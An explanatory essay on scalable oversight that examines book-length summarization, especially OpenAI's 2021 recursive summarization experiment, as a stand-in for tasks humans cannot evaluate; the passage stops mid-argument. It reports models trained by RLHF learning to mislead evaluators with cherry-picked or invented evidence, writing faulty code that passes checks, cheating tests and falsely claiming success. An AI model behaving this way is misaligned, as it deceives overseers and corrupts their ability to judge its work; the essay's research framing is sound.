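# Why book-length reading tasks stand in for tasks humans cannot evaluate

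## The need for practice tasks that evaluators cannot judge

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving AI systems reliable feedback on work that people find very hard or slow to evaluate. Researchers who study it need tasks to practise on. In one of the best known, a language model summarizes a whole novel or answers questions about it, and people who have not read the book must judge the result, much as a future supervisor would have to judge AI work that is beyond them. Researchers use this stand-in task to imitate tasks that nobody can yet evaluate. They need stand-ins because of how human judgment is used to train models.

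### How human judgments train a model

A computer program can score a model's performance on some tasks, such as video games, but on many useful tasks only a person can. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) describe two ways a person can contribute. In a demonstration, the person writes the output the model should have produced, and the developers train the model to imitate it. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two model outputs. Each demonstration or choice is called a label.

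Training requires far more judgments than people can give, so developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what a person would have chosen. It gives every output a score r, and training adjusts the scores until the difference between two of them matches the log odds of the human choice:

log [P(person prefers A) / P(person prefers B)] = r(A) − r(B)

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means odds of about seven to one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the original model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

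No step in this chain checks the labels against the facts. Random labeling mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but if all the labelers make the same mistake, the reward model cannot distinguish it from a preference.

### What happens when the judge cannot tell

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how much damage this does. They distinguished between whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score, but a model can earn a higher score either by being right more often or by making errors that evaluators miss.

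Their main test used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces). Three to five readers without a time limit had established the right answer to each question. The evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers, using the passage and the model's argument for its choice. When the model was trained with a reward model that had learned from general chat preferences, human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points but correctness barely changed, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. With a reward model that had learned from human judgments of this task, the error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Evaluators then accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The model had learned to cherry-pick evidence from the passage or make it up. In a parallel test on programming, it learned to write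 faulty programs that passed the simple checks evaluators ran.

The models were small, with seven billion parameters, and the three-minute limit was harsh, so the percentages are a poor guide to present systems. But in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute expect the mechanism to matter more as AI agents take over AI safety research. Much of that research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If training rewards whatever reviewers approve, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and more labels of the same kind would not help.

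### Two meanings of scalable oversight

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the field's two definitions of scalable oversight. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as the effective use of limited human oversight in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) described it as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". A company with ten million easy customer-service transcripts to check has a problem under the 2016 definition, because it has too few people to check them all, but not under the 2022 one, because people can judge each transcript. Both definitions involve an oversight gap, a difference between what the AI system produces and what its human evaluators can reliably judge.

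Most proposed remedies use AI systems to help the evaluator. A model might point out flaws in another model's work, or two models might argue opposite sides before a human judge. In task decomposition, people or models repeatedly split a large task until a person can judge each piece. These ideas are years old, but *Comprehension Audits* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such a protocol in production. Bowkis and colleagues also treat the problem as unsolved.

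### The dilemma of measuring without ground truth

Part of the difficulty is telling whether a remedy works. Suppose a laboratory has a method for laypeople to supervise a model on a task that no human can evaluate. To test the method, the laboratory must compare the laypeople's verdicts with ground truth, a trusted answer or rating. But nobody can supply that answer if the task is truly beyond human evaluation, so the laboratory has nothing to compare the verdicts with. Asking the laypeople whether they feel sure does not help, because evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment grew more confident in wrong answers after the model's training.

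Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments from his time at OpenAI, framed the same point as a classification problem without labels, and conceded that progress on it looks impossible to measure at first. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that an overseer may one day see a system trained by such a method do something that looks wrong, and will have to decide whether the system is at fault or the overseer has misunderstood.

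Leike answered that the impossible version leaves out other tasks on which researchers can find out the truth. Sometimes they can observe the outcome, for instance by running a program. They can also insert an error into an answer and be fairly sure that the altered version is worse, even without knowing how good the original was. It is hard, though, to make planted errors resemble natural ones. Or they can design a task so that they already know the answer. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the checks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The testers could tell that these claims were false because they knew the tasks were impossible.

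None of this is a full rehearsal of a person supervising a more capable system on open-ended work, so researchers turned to a different arrangement.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed an approach called sandwiching in 2021. Researchers choose work that is beyond some people but not others, because they cannot yet practise on work that is beyond everyone. The model's capability then lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group supervises the model, with whatever help the oversight method provides, and tries to match the judgments the more capable group would make.

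Her example was health advice. In their retelling, Bowman and colleagues explain that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician knows, but also on a great deal of outdated or debunked research and uninformed social media posts. A user who asked about a symptom might get an answer based on either. The challenge is for people without medical training to draw only appropriate advice from the model. They might ask the same question in many different ways, and accept an answer only if it stays the same each time and comes with reasonable-sounding evidence. Clinicians examine the result once these users are satisfied with it.

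The clinicians may do nothing until it is time to measure the result. In the design that Bowman and colleagues built on Cotra's proposal, the non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written, so the medical literature is off limits too. The rule is there because the experiment imitates a future in which no expert exists to ask, even though nobody would want a health adviser built this way. If a clinician corrected even a few answers, a good result might be due more to the clinician than to the method. The experts are used only to measure the gap between a model supervised by non-experts and one supervised by experts.

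Some expert knowledge still reaches the method through the scores. After the experts score one attempt, the researchers revise their method and try again, and over many rounds they could end up fitting it to the graders. Bowman and colleagues therefore set the stricter goal of finding a technique that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without any feedback from the experts.

The design is still used. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-experts want a piece of software but lack the expertise to specify it fully. The model drafts a requirements document under their supervision, and an expert who took no part in the drafting evaluates the document.

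### Four conditions for a stand-in task

If sandwiching is to say anything about oversight, the task has to meet four conditions.

A practice task must be one that ordinary evaluators fail when they work alone, because otherwise the method under test has no failure to correct. Whether they fail depends on the people as well as the task, so researchers have to check. When Bowman and colleagues ran a first experiment with five participants on each of two question-answering tasks, one person in each group did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on exam questions, 89% against 49% on timed reading questions) and beat the model's best result. The researchers left both people out of the results because the design depends on participants lacking something the model can supply.

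The correct answer must be obtainable without relying on the evaluators or the method. It can come from experts or from an existing answer key, which Bowman and colleagues used instead of experts. This condition is in tension with the previous one, since the task must be too hard for some people but feasible for others. It also limits the approach because, as Leike pointed out, at some stage there will be no better-informed humans left to hire. Whether success carries over to systems beyond that stage is a separate dispute.

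The AI system must have most of the knowledge the task requires but not use it reliably. A layperson could not get good advice from a model with no medical knowledge, and the experiment's failure would reflect what the model lacked rather than the quality of the oversight. The experiment also would not test oversight if the model already gave perfect advice, because there would be nothing to correct.

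Finally, the method must not depend on peculiarities of the task. For example, accepting only consistent answers works if the model's true statements agree with one another and its errors vary. But if most writing on a subject repeats one popular myth, the model might give the myth as its answer every time, and the method would accept it. A good score on one task could reflect a feature of that task that happens to suit the method, and this condition is the hardest of the four to verify with a single experiment.

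### Three reasons an evaluator may fail

Evaluators can fail at a task for quite different reasons, and a stand-in task may reproduce one of them without the others.

Sometimes an evaluator is able to judge the work but does not have enough time. A shop owner with one free afternoon, for example, could check any line of the year's accounts but not all of them. Better evaluation methods may not solve this problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that even if people could establish whether any given action of a powerful AI system is acceptable, checking every action this way would cost too much, so developers will hand much of the checking to cheaper, less accurate AI judges.

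In an information gap, the evaluator lacks material that the AI system has. A traveller who phones a neighbour to ask whether the storm damaged the roof can understand the answer but cannot tell whether it is true. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a robotic hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The evaluators saw only a flat image and could not tell whether the hand was grasping the object or only in front of it, so the robot learned to place its hand between them and the object.

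An ability gap exists when an evaluator could not judge the work even with all the material and ample time. A patient can study her own brain scan for a week and be no more able to tell whether the radiologist read it correctly. She could in principle train as a radiologist, so the term has to refer to evaluators' current abilities. No such training would exist for work beyond every human.

*Open Problems* classifies mistakes from limited time and missing information as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could reasonably address them. It classifies the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental, because overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. It also notes that these causes can overlap, since an evaluator who has all the information but no time to look at it is in effect missing the information.

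A person who has not read a novel cannot readily tell whether a one-page summary of it is accurate, and the books that Wu and colleagues used to train their model at OpenAI in 2021 averaged more than 100,000 words. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists book summarization among tasks whose complexity makes evaluation difficult, along with writing complex code and predicting the weather. This seems to overstate the difficulty of judging a book summary. Most adults who had read the book could say whether a summary was fair, which is not true of a weather model, and this suggests that the difficulty comes mainly from the effort of reading the book and the information an evaluator lacks without doing so.

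Book-length reading tasks appeal to researchers who need a stand-in for tasks humans cannot evaluate. Evaluators who have not read the book cannot judge answers about it without help. A language model can summarize individual passages competently even when it fails to follow the whole book. Many other kinds of long documents pose a similar problem, so a method that works on books might transfer to them. Researchers can also establish the correct answers by paying people to read the book, without needing specialists such as clinicians.

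## How OpenAI's 2021 experiment used unread novels

In 2021, Wu and six colleagues on OpenAI's alignment team, including Jan Leike, taught GPT-3 to summarize whole books with the help of people who had not read them. They wanted a task that people find hard to supervise, which they said can happen when judging the work takes too much time or requires specialist knowledge. A summary of a subfield of science would have both problems. Developers could score such a summary by something easier to measure, such as how many of its words relate to the topic, but then the model would learn to write whatever raises that score. The team instead used task decomposition.

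In the most general version of this idea, a model decides how to split a task. For a research report on climate change, it might create one subtask to list the most promising measures, then another to assess how effective it is to reduce food waste. Books allow a much simpler version, because a program can divide the text by length and the model then has the same task for every piece, which is to summarize it.

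### One novel through the procedure

For a novel of average length in the experiment, a program removes the publishing details and cuts the rest into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each, at chapter or paragraph breaks where it can. The model summarizes each passage. The program joins these summaries in order, in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarizes each group, which leaves about 20 summaries. The model then summarizes those in groups of up to eight, and finally turns the remaining two or three summaries into one summary of the whole book.

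| Level | Summaries per book | What the model summarizes | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| Section | about 20 | 10 to 13 passage summaries | 192 tokens |
| Part | 2 or 3 | up to 8 section summaries | 384 tokens |
| Whole book | 1 | the part summaries | 384 tokens |

A passage from the middle of a novel often makes little sense alone, so the model also receives summaries of the earlier text, as many as fit in its short context window (the amount of text it can process at once). For pages 5 and 6, for example, it receives those two pages and the most recent summaries of pages 1 to 4.

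Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts for one text, *Romeo and Juliet*. The play's 25,433 words became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then seven totaling 692, then a final summary of 116. The final summary is about 1/220 the length of the play, but no single step shortened the text more than about eightfold. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it through the earlier summaries to the passage it came from.

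### What the labelers judged

OpenAI trained its labelers, who were hourly workers fluent in English. At the passage level, a labeler read the passage and summaries of the text before it, then either wrote a summary or chose between summaries by the model. Under the guidelines, labelers judged whether a summary covered what was important, was accurate, and made sense on its own. At higher levels, they also gave credit for describing larger arcs and themes rather than listing events. Because a longer summary can include more, they judged how well each one used its length.

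Above the passage level, labelers worked only from summaries, not from the book. At the section level, a labeler read about a dozen short summaries, usually written by the model, and judged a summary of them. At the top level, a labeler judged the summary of a typical novel after reading two or three summaries of its parts, which total fewer than a thousand words even at their maximum length.

Wu and colleagues told the labelers to judge each summary only against its direct input, not against the part of the book it was supposed to cover. If a passage summary wrongly says the heroine's letter came from her brother instead of her husband, a summary at the next level that repeats the mistake counts as accurate, and one that names the husband, perhaps by a lucky guess, counts as wrong. During training, the reward for each summary also depended on that summary alone, so the model was not penalized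 at the passage level for leaving out a detail that would matter 300 pages later.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge each summary against the book itself. Labelers could have used the model's lower-level summaries as an aid and checked the original text when those summaries were confusing or contradictory. The team put this off because their models could take in so little text, and because it would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work harder.

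During training, labelers judged short summaries of short texts, not summaries of whole books. They could see the full text being summarized, so this was an ordinary task for RLHF. Not having read the book didn't handicap them, because the instructions made the book irrelevant to the task. It mattered only for assessing whether thousands of correct judgments about small pieces add up to a good summary of the whole, which the training labels could not be used to determine.

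### Training on the opening pages

The order of training also limited how much of each book the labelers worked on. Labels for higher-level summaries help little while the summaries below them are poor, so the team began with the first 10 to 13 passages of each book. Once those summaries looked reasonable, the team added the section summary that combines them, and only later moved on to the whole book. Labelers usually worked through the opening passages in one sitting, so they had read a little more of the book than the model saw for any one summary, but these passages made up only about a twentieth of an average book.

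A model trained only on these opening sections did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. This is probably the most encouraging result for scalable oversight, because it suggests that longer books do not require more human feedback. For a novel ten times as long, the model would have to write about ten times as many summaries, but the procedure would add only about one more level, and no labeler would face a larger task.

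The same result shows no improvement from the labels at higher levels, which come closest to a judgment of the whole book. The last and most heavily trained model trained on them was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug in their code. They did find that labelers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so feedback at the higher levels may have been less reliable.

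### The test by people who had read the books

OpenAI tested the final summaries using the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, which were too new to have been in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, which took over 12 hours on average, and each wrote a summary. They then rated each other's summaries and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Labelers agreed on which of two model summaries was better nearly 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

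Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), a 6 was similar to the rating of an average human summary. Each version of the model wrote three summaries per book, or 120 in all, so 5% is only about six summaries. On average, the model's summaries were still far worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

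One summary of Ann Napolitano's novel *Dear Edward*, in which a boy is the only survivor of a plane crash, received a 6. It covered the crash, the boy's life with his aunt and uncle, the fortune he inherits and gives away, and his return to the crash site. But it also had him receive a letter from a man who, judging by the human summary, had died on the plane. The best human summary of the book scored 6.7.

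Only 34 of the 40 books were fiction. The other six, which included Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, were all among the 11 books whose model summaries had the highest average ratings, so the novels alone must have a lower average than the full set. Wu and colleagues had expected this, and had trained mainly on fiction because they thought it was the hardest kind of book to summarize.

The form of the feedback also mattered. The largest models, with 175 billion parameters, clearly did better when they learned from comparisons than when they only imitated human demonstrations. The advantage was smaller for models with 6 billion parameters. In a separate experiment on opening passages with a 6-billion-parameter model, 10,000 demonstrations plus 10,000 comparisons produced better summaries than 20,000 demonstrations, even though people make comparisons about three times as fast as they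 write demonstrations.

The most important finding for oversight is that whole-book summaries were rated significantly lower than the individual steps at any level. Labelers could be fairly satisfied with every step while readers of the book were dissatisfied with the result, partly because small errors accumulate from one level to the next. Without the 40-book test, the team would have had only the labelers' judgments of individual steps and would have overestimated the model.

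The team also tested its models on BookSum, an existing collection of books with reference summaries. The largest models beat earlier systems by 3 to 4 points on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap between two texts. But ROUGE is close to the kind of easy substitute the project wanted to avoid, and a high score is weak evidence that a reader of the book would accept the summary.

### Asking questions of a book

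Wu and colleagues also tested whether their model's summaries contained the answers to questions about the original text. They used NarrativeQA, a set of questions about complete books and film scripts, and gave the summaries from one level below the top to a separate question-answering model. That model's answers scored about 21 on one measure of overlap with the correct answers, compared with 32 for the best earlier system. OpenAI corrected its original claim about these results after learning of the better earlier work.

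In a small trial, the team then added the question to the text at every level and told the summarizing model to answer it, or to summarize whatever was relevant if it found no answer. This turned the procedure into a search of the whole book for one piece of information. The researchers checked 100 questions themselves and judged that 29 could be answered correctly from the output, compared with 10 from ordinary summaries. In another 8 cases the new output gave part of the answer or enough to infer it, compared with 12 for ordinary summaries.

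The ordinary summaries did worse because the model had to decide what to leave out before anyone asked a question. If a passage summary omits a minor character's job, the model can't use the summary to answer a question about it, but a model that knows the question in advance can easily look for that detail. For checking a particular statement about a book, a model that searches for the answer is therefore more useful than a general summary. Relatedly, Wu and colleagues thought their preferred design would work especially well if the labelers' helper could also answer questions.

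The improvement took a lot of computation because every question required a new pass through the whole book, which meant more than 200 steps for a book of average length. Even then, the model failed to answer most of the questions correctly. Some of these failures were due to errors in NarrativeQA, where a substantial share of the questions seemed to be attached to the wrong book.

### The argument for using books

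Wu and colleagues say that their main interest was in extending human feedback to hard problems, and that books were a means to this end. Their reasoning, together with that in OpenAI's post, can be set out as follows:

1. As AI systems take on more complex tasks, people will find it harder to judge their work, and subtle problems will be harder to detect.
2. Scoring something easier to measure does not solve this, because a model can do well on the substitute and badly on the real task.
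3. People must therefore be able to give feedback on the real task, and their ability to evaluate must grow with the models' capabilities.
4. Help from other models might give people this ability.
5. To find out whether it does, researchers need a task that people already find difficult or slow to evaluate.
6. Summarizing a book is such a task, because a person who judges the summary directly has to read the whole book.
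7. With model-written summaries of the parts, people can supervise the task without reading the book, and others who have read it can test the result.
8. The same general techniques could work for tasks other than summarizing books.

If all of this is right, a good result with books is progress toward supervising AI systems on work that people cannot evaluate alone.

The experiment bears mainly on premise 7 and supports part of it. People who had not read the books supplied the feedback, and the models trained on it improved. But labelers rewarded summaries for being faithful to other summaries, which was a substitute for the real goal of being faithful to the book. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that the top-level reward would have corresponded to the true one under their preferred design. By the reasoning of premise 2, a model can do well on such a substitute and badly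 on the real task. The low ratings for summaries of whole books suggest that this happened to some extent.

Premise 5 treats "difficult" and "slow" as interchangeable, but Wu and colleagues began with them as two separate problems. Judging a summary of a popular novel mostly takes time, so success with novels is better evidence about slow tasks than about tasks that require expertise.

Premise 8 has the least support because the experiment involved only one kind of task. Wu and colleagues say that their way of splitting the work applies only to summarization, and that it remains an open problem which tasks people can usefully split. They say their results show a practical approach for difficult tasks with long documents. In its post, OpenAI describes the work as the first large-scale experiment on scaling alignment techniques, which does not imply that the problem is solved.

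### How the experiment meets the four conditions

A stand-in task should be one that ordinary evaluators fail at without help. Wu and colleagues did not test this, since they never asked people who had not read a book to rate a summary of it unaided. It is reasonable to assume that such people would fail to judge statements about the plot, but they can still recognize some bad summaries. For example, one model trained only to imitate demonstrations repeated a single sentence about *Dear Edward* over and over, which a rater could reject without having read the novel. An unaided group would have shown how much of the difference between good and bad summaries is visible without the book, and therefore how large the oversight gap was.

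The experiment does much better on the need for independent ground truth. The people who rated the final summaries had read the books, and the team kept all 40 books out of training. But these readers gave an overall opinion of each summary rather than an answer key, so two readers can agree that a summary deserves a 5 without having noticed the same mistakes.

The third condition was that the AI system should have most of the knowledge the task requires but use it unreliably. In Cotra's medical example, the model already has that knowledge. Here the book supplies it, and the procedure shows the model every passage, but by the last step the model sees only a few hundred words of summary, without whatever earlier steps left out. A reader's low rating could mean that the model had failed to use what was in the summary, or that the necessary detail had never reached the last step. Better feedback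 on the last step would help only in the first case.

The method also depends heavily on features peculiar to the task, a risk noted in the last condition. A text comes in a fixed order, a program can cut it anywhere without understanding it, and a summary of summaries is still a summary. Writing a report on climate change has none of these properties. Someone must first work out which smaller questions would settle the large one, and notice when an important question is missing. OpenAI's model never had to learn this, because the program did all the splitting.

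## What checking a book costs, and which claims need all of it

OpenAI's labelers took 12 hours or more to read a test book, then over an hour on average to write its summary. Wu and colleagues report that during training, a labeler generally spent 10 to 15 minutes reading one piece and writing its summary, and about as long on a set of three comparisons. A summary of a whole book therefore took more than 50 times as much human time as a summary of one piece, and this difference makes books useful as a stand-in task.

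### The labeling budget in books

Wu and colleagues estimated that the time needed for 100,000 labels would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 books. At 13 hours per book, that is 26,000 hours, or a little over 15 minutes per label. The true number would probably have been lower, because labelers made comparisons three at a time. If all 100,000 labels had been comparisons, they would have taken roughly 5,600 to 8,300 hours, enough for only 430 to 640 books.

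There were few quicker ways to get whole-book summaries. Online study guides typically cover only a few hundred well-known books. One reader could in principle write several summaries of the same book, spreading the 12 hours over all of them, but OpenAI found it difficult to get contractors to write distinct summaries. Reading time is easier to spread over ratings, since a person who has read a book can rate many summaries of it.

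### Checking one book in full

None of this makes it cheap to verify the summary of a particular book. Take a novel of 130,000 tokens, which is about the average length of the 67 books for which Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, collected true and false claims. At 600 tokens each, it has about 217 passages. The procedure then adds roughly 20 section summaries, three part summaries and one final summary, for a total of 241. OpenAI's labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage:

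217 passages × 2.5 minutes ≈ 543 minutes ≈ 9 hours

This is just the time it takes to read the novel in pieces. Choosing between two summaries adds 1.5 minutes per passage, for a total of about 14.5 hours, not counting the 24 summaries at higher levels. Reading the book would be quicker than checking every step.

Task decomposition saves time only because labelers judge a sample of the pieces. Judging ten of the 241 pieces would take about two hours, and a reward model trained on judgments like these can score the rest. This works for training, where the developer mainly needs to know which outputs people tend to prefer. It is much less reassuring to someone relying on a single summary, because an important mistake may be in one of the 231 pieces that no labeler judged.

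Tracing one doubtful statement back to the text takes much less time. The checker reads three part summaries, eight section summaries, 13 passage summaries and one passage. Even if every summary is as long as the limits allow, that is just under 5,000 tokens, or about 20 minutes at the labelers' reading speed. But Wu and colleagues claim this advantage only for a "relatively isolated fact", and much of what people want to know about a novel is not isolated.

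### Claims that one page can settle

Suppose a summary includes the claim that the heroine sells the house. If she does, an evaluator needs only the page on which she sells it. If she doesn't, a passage might contradict the claim, such as one in which she leaves the house to her son. Otherwise, the evaluator has to read the whole novel to be sure there is no sale. One page can disprove a claim that something never happens, but confirming it may require the whole novel.

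| Claim | What shows that it is true | What shows that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| She sells the house | The page with the sale | A page that contradicts it, or else the whole book |
| She never goes home again | The whole book | The page on which she goes home |
| She lies to her sister four times | The whole book | A fifth lie, or the whole book if there are fewer than four |
| The summary omits nothing important | The whole book | The missing event, if the evaluator can tell that it is important |
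| She marries him out of pity | Evidence from many scenes | Evidence from many scenes, which readers may weigh differently |

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had people check model-written summaries of books they had already read, covering 3,158 claims about 26 recent works of fiction. One claim was that a character named Patricia discovers that June has sold her daughter's manuscript and confronts her. The reader rejected it because Patricia never confronts June, which no single page could show. Readers needed indirect reasoning about the story to refute about half of the 205 false claims analyzed, while the text directly contradicted 37%. For 107 of the 3,158 claims, readers could not cite any evidence for or against.

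A page reference can also seem to support a false claim. One model that Karpinska and colleagues tested accepted the claim that the writers on a train all missed an excursion to a gorge because they had to stay for a festival event. It cited a real passage in which chairs are set out for the festival's guests while other passengers go sailing. But an evaluator who looked up only that passage would not have learned that an accomplished writer named Juliet had gone on the trip.

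Karpinska and colleagues asked readers how much text it takes to check each of 121 pairs of claims about eight books. One or two sentences were enough for 12% of the pairs and a longer continuous passage for 40%, while 48% required reasoning over the whole book. A reference to the right page or chapter could therefore settle about half of them. People wrote these claims as test items, so an ordinary summary may contain a different mix.

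An evaluator can check some claims that draw on distant parts of a book without reading all of it, if someone supplies the right passages. *Storyline Trees* (2026) distinguishes detail questions, which usually depend on a very small stretch of text, from multi-hop questions, which combine passages that are not next to each other. *Narrative World Model* (2026), which describes a memory system for writers of long fiction, reports that a model given the full text of the relevant chapters correctly answered all 176 multi-hop questions in a test. The evidence for a typical question came to about 14,000 characters, which an evaluator could read in about 15 minutes. But it is hard for the evaluator to know whether the supplied chapters include everything relevant.

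Counting is a clear example of this difficulty. *Storyline Trees* has one category for questions about how often something appears in a novel and another for questions about the full range of years or places in the story. A single overlooked scene can change the answer, even though these questions may take no special insight. A text search helps when counting something with a fixed name, as a character usually has, but it helps much less when counting a character's lies.

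Claims about motive and theme can also be hard to check. *NarraBench* (2025), a classification of questions about narrative, lists what motivates a character and how much time has passed as questions that concern the whole text. It treats the second as having a definite answer and the first as depending on the reader's perspective. One of Kim and colleagues' readers said that for claims about writing style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book". Another could tell right away whether a claim about a book's themes was true, but sometimes struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Without one, an evaluator who had not read the book would have to take the reader's word for it.

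### Misreadings of three kinds of text

The amount of text an evaluator needs also depends on how the model went wrong. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but OpenAI's model summarized the passage without the rest of the chapter and described a marriage proposal. An evaluator who read only that passage could easily make the same mistake, but reading a few more pages would correct it.

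In OpenAI's summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave. The error probably comes from a line he speaks to the poison, "To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee", which does not reveal whom he means to kill. He already believes Juliet is dead, so an evaluator who read the whole scene would find the error quickly. Most people would not need to read it, because they know how the play ends.

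In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) tried to reduce such errors by giving the model passages from the original text when it merges summaries, either alongside the summaries or in place of them. This generally improved faithfulness scores for novels and court documents. The scores were automatic, and some compare a summary with the source text, so they may favor copied wording. Still, the approach seems well suited to the mistake about Romeo's poison, because the model could correct it by seeing the surrounding lines.

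It is less clear how this would help with a mystery novel, where an early detail may turn out to be important only later. A labeler has no reason to object when a passage summary omits the detail, because it looks minor at that point. Wu and colleagues raise a similar problem with small signs of growing love or resentment. Each may be too slight to include in a chapter summary, but together they form a main theme of the book.

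The narrator of Benjamin Stevenson's *Everyone on the Train Is a Suspect* hints that the first victim will be poisoned when he mentions that a drink with the man inspired his book. A model in Karpinska and colleagues' tests correctly rejected the claim that such hints begin only in chapter 11, but its evidence was a bloodied handprint and a dripping weapon from the prologue, which the narrator mentions only as typical elements of a mystery novel's opening. An evaluator who looked up the passage would have found the quoted words and might well have accepted them, since only someone who knows about the poison can recognize the real hint.

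*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a way to detect unsupported statements in model answers. The method checks individual passages, but treats the result only as a hint about where to look. A model acting as a judge must then read the entire source and find the evidence again. This guards against misleading passages, but a person who followed the same rule would have to read the whole book.

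### What a spot check misses

An evaluator who cannot check every claim might check a few at random. Suppose a summary contains m claims, of which k are false, and the evaluator checks q of them. The chance of missing every false claim is

P(miss) = C(m − k, q) / C(m, q)

where C(n, q) is the number of ways to choose q items from n. The numerator counts the selections that contain only true claims, and the denominator counts all possible selections. For a summary with 20 claims, the chances are:

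| False claims | 5 checked | 10 checked | 15 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 55% | 24% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 11% | 1% |

If exactly one of 20 claims is wrong, an evaluator who checks five at random has a one-in-four chance of finding the error. To have a 95% chance, the evaluator would need to check 19.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest realistic values for these numbers. Their summaries contained about 24 claims each, and readers marked 247 of the 3,158 claims as unfaithful, or about two per summary. Checking five random claims in such a summary would miss both errors 62% of the time. Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model they tested in 2024, made only about one such error for every two summaries. Evaluators have to check more claims to find an error when a model makes fewer of them.

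The formula holds only if the evaluator picks claims at random and always recognizes a false claim after checking it. If the evaluator consults only one page and has an even chance of recognizing the error, the chance of missing a single error with five checks rises from 75% to 87.5%. An evaluator in a hurry may also check only claims with page references, and would then miss any error in a claim about absence or motive that has no page reference.

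Spot checks work much better for grading a model than for certifying a summary. If a developer checks five claims in each of 100 summaries, and each summary has one false claim among 20, the developer can expect to find about 25 errors in 500 checks. This gives a fair estimate of the error rate, even though the errors in about 75 of the summaries will go undetected.

Sampling claims from a summary cannot reveal what it leaves out. Kim and colleagues' readers rated about 90% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, but still complained of omissions in 52% of its summaries and in between 65% and 85% of the other models' summaries. Outside knowledge can help an evaluator notice an omission. OpenAI's labelers reported that one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency, which people would notice without opening the book. They would not have that kind of knowledge about an unfamiliar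 novel.

### Which book tasks leave a real gap

A novel's length matters only when the evaluator has access to the text but not enough time to read it. An evaluator who is not allowed to open the book cannot check even the sale of the house, but researchers could create that information gap with any document, including a two-page lease.

An evaluator who has the text can use page references to settle most questions about who did what, where and when. The references also make invented evidence easy to detect. In Karpinska and colleagues' tests, one model supported a correct verdict with a quotation that appears nowhere in the novel, which a text search would show in seconds. OpenAI's labelers most often reported that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong person, and an evaluator can usually detect this on the relevant page. A quiz about plot details is therefore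 a poor stand-in task if evaluators have the book and reliable page references.

The labelers' next complaint was that the model often failed to pick out the important information. References do little to help an evaluator check for that, confirm that something never happens, or decide which early details turned out to matter. For these tasks, the evaluator must either spend the 12 hours or rely on help good enough to make those hours unnecessary.

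The most useful tasks for research depend on the whole book and still have a definite answer. New readers checked 152 of Karpinska and colleagues' true and false claims and agreed with the original labels on 148. This suggests that people who have read a book can reliably establish what happens in it, although the figure covers claims of every scope, not only those that depend on the whole book. Questions about motive and theme may leave just as large a gap between evaluator and reader, but people who have read the book can disagree about the answers. If an evaluator then disagrees with a reader, researchers cannot easily tell whether the oversight method failed or the two people interpreted the novel differently.

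## The objection that a determined reader can still check

People who have read a novel agree almost perfectly about what happens in it. This makes novels convenient for researchers, but it also invites an objection. The task is supposed to imitate work that humans cannot evaluate, and humans can evaluate it:

1. Anyone with a free weekend can verify a summary of a novel by reading the novel.
2. Every page of the novel is within the reader's understanding.
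3. So if people who have not read the book judge the summary well with an AI system's help, the system has saved them labor. It has not enabled them to judge anything they could not have judged by themselves.

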